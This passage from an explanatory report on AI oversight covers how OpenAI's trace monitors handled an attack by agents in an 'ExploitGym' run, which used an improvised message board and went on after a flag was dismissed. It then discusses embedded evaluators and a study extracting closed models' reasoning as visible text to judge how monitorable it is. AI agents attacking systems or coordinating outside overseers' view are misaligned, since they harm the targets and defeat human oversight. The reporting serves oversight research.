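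OpenAI also claims that its current trace monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but decided that the run did not need to stop.

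In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Wijk and colleagues started work more than two weeks after the attack ended, and at first had only the transcripts OpenAI had selected. Embedded evaluators could request records sooner, follow a model through training, and challenge a decision like the one on June 27.

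Even evaluators embedded at the developer would depend on it for this kind of evidence unless they could choose which raw traces to read and publish their findings without its approval.

### Studying closed models through extracted text

Researchers without such access have tried to study closed models by getting them to reason in their visible output. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) used this approach to compare two Claude models with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A method that works on models from different companies would be useful, since OpenAI's monitorability study could not include the Claude 4 models.

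Luo and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning of every model except Astra and had all the models write out their reasoning as visible text. Astra's hidden reasoning can't be switched off, so they used its lowest setting. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved with no reasoning, with its normal hidden reasoning, and with visible reasoning, in that order.

| Model | Competition math (80 problems) | Humanity's Last Exam (100) | Coding (100) |
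|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 / 86.3 / 85.0 | 24 / 33 / 27 | 58 / 83 / 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5 / 77.5 / 81.3 | 17 / 21 / 22 | 52 / 77 / 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 / 97.5 / 91.3 | 13 / 25 / 23 | 47 / 90 / 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – / 97.5 / 93.8 | – / 35 / 32 | – / 92 / 89 |

Visible reasoning usually worked nearly as well as hidden reasoning. One exception was Opus on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, where hidden reasoning added nine points and visible reasoning added only three.

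Luo and colleagues raise the possibility that the text may be a rationale for an answer the model has already reached. This is unlikely for most of the math problems, because Sol's score rose from 25.0% to 91.3% when it wrote the text before answering. But the higher score doesn't prove that the text describes Sol's computation, because even a row of dots can improve a model's answers. The text is also not a copy of a hidden trace, and Sol might reason differently when its normal reasoning is on.

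The researchers tested the resemblance by using the same method on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, whose real traces are available. The visible reasoning shared much of its wording with the real traces and had a broadly similar structure. This is decent evidence that the method can be used to compare the general style of different models, but it doesn't establish that a model wrote a particular sentence in its hidden trace. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack would have needed that sentence-level evidence.

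Astra's texts were the shortest and reached an answer most directly. When checking that 420261 divided by 101 is 4161, Astra wrote little more than the numbers and "yes", while Sol and Opus multiplied 4161 by 101. Astra's text was also the hardest to shrink with a standard compression program, which the researchers take as a sign that it is less repetitive. Short texts tend to compress poorly, so this may partly reflect their length.

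The comparison has other weaknesses. Sol and Astra received instructions written specifically for them, which could have affected how much they wrote. Some of Astra's reasoning might also have stayed hidden, although Luo and colleagues report getting reasoning text even when a provider counted no hidden tokens. Still, OpenAI itself found that Astra's traces are shorter than Sol's, which makes the overall result more believable.

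The researchers also gave each model's reasoning to other models. Stronger models could use Astra's text with little loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer already written in it. If weaker models also struggle with Astra's real traces, developers could not save money by using a cheap model to monitor them.

This kind of research may also break the providers' rules, as OpenAI's warnings to o1 users suggest. Luo and colleagues have a better defence than people who decode encrypted traces, because they mostly switched the hidden reasoning off, and asking a model to show its working is an ordinary request. But they present their method as a way to extract hidden reasoning, and a company could use it to collect training data.

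The study used only 280 problems, so it seems to have done little commercial harm, and it gave outsiders a rare comparison between companies. But a provider could close the researchers' accounts or block the method, and then nobody outside the company could repeat the work on Astra.
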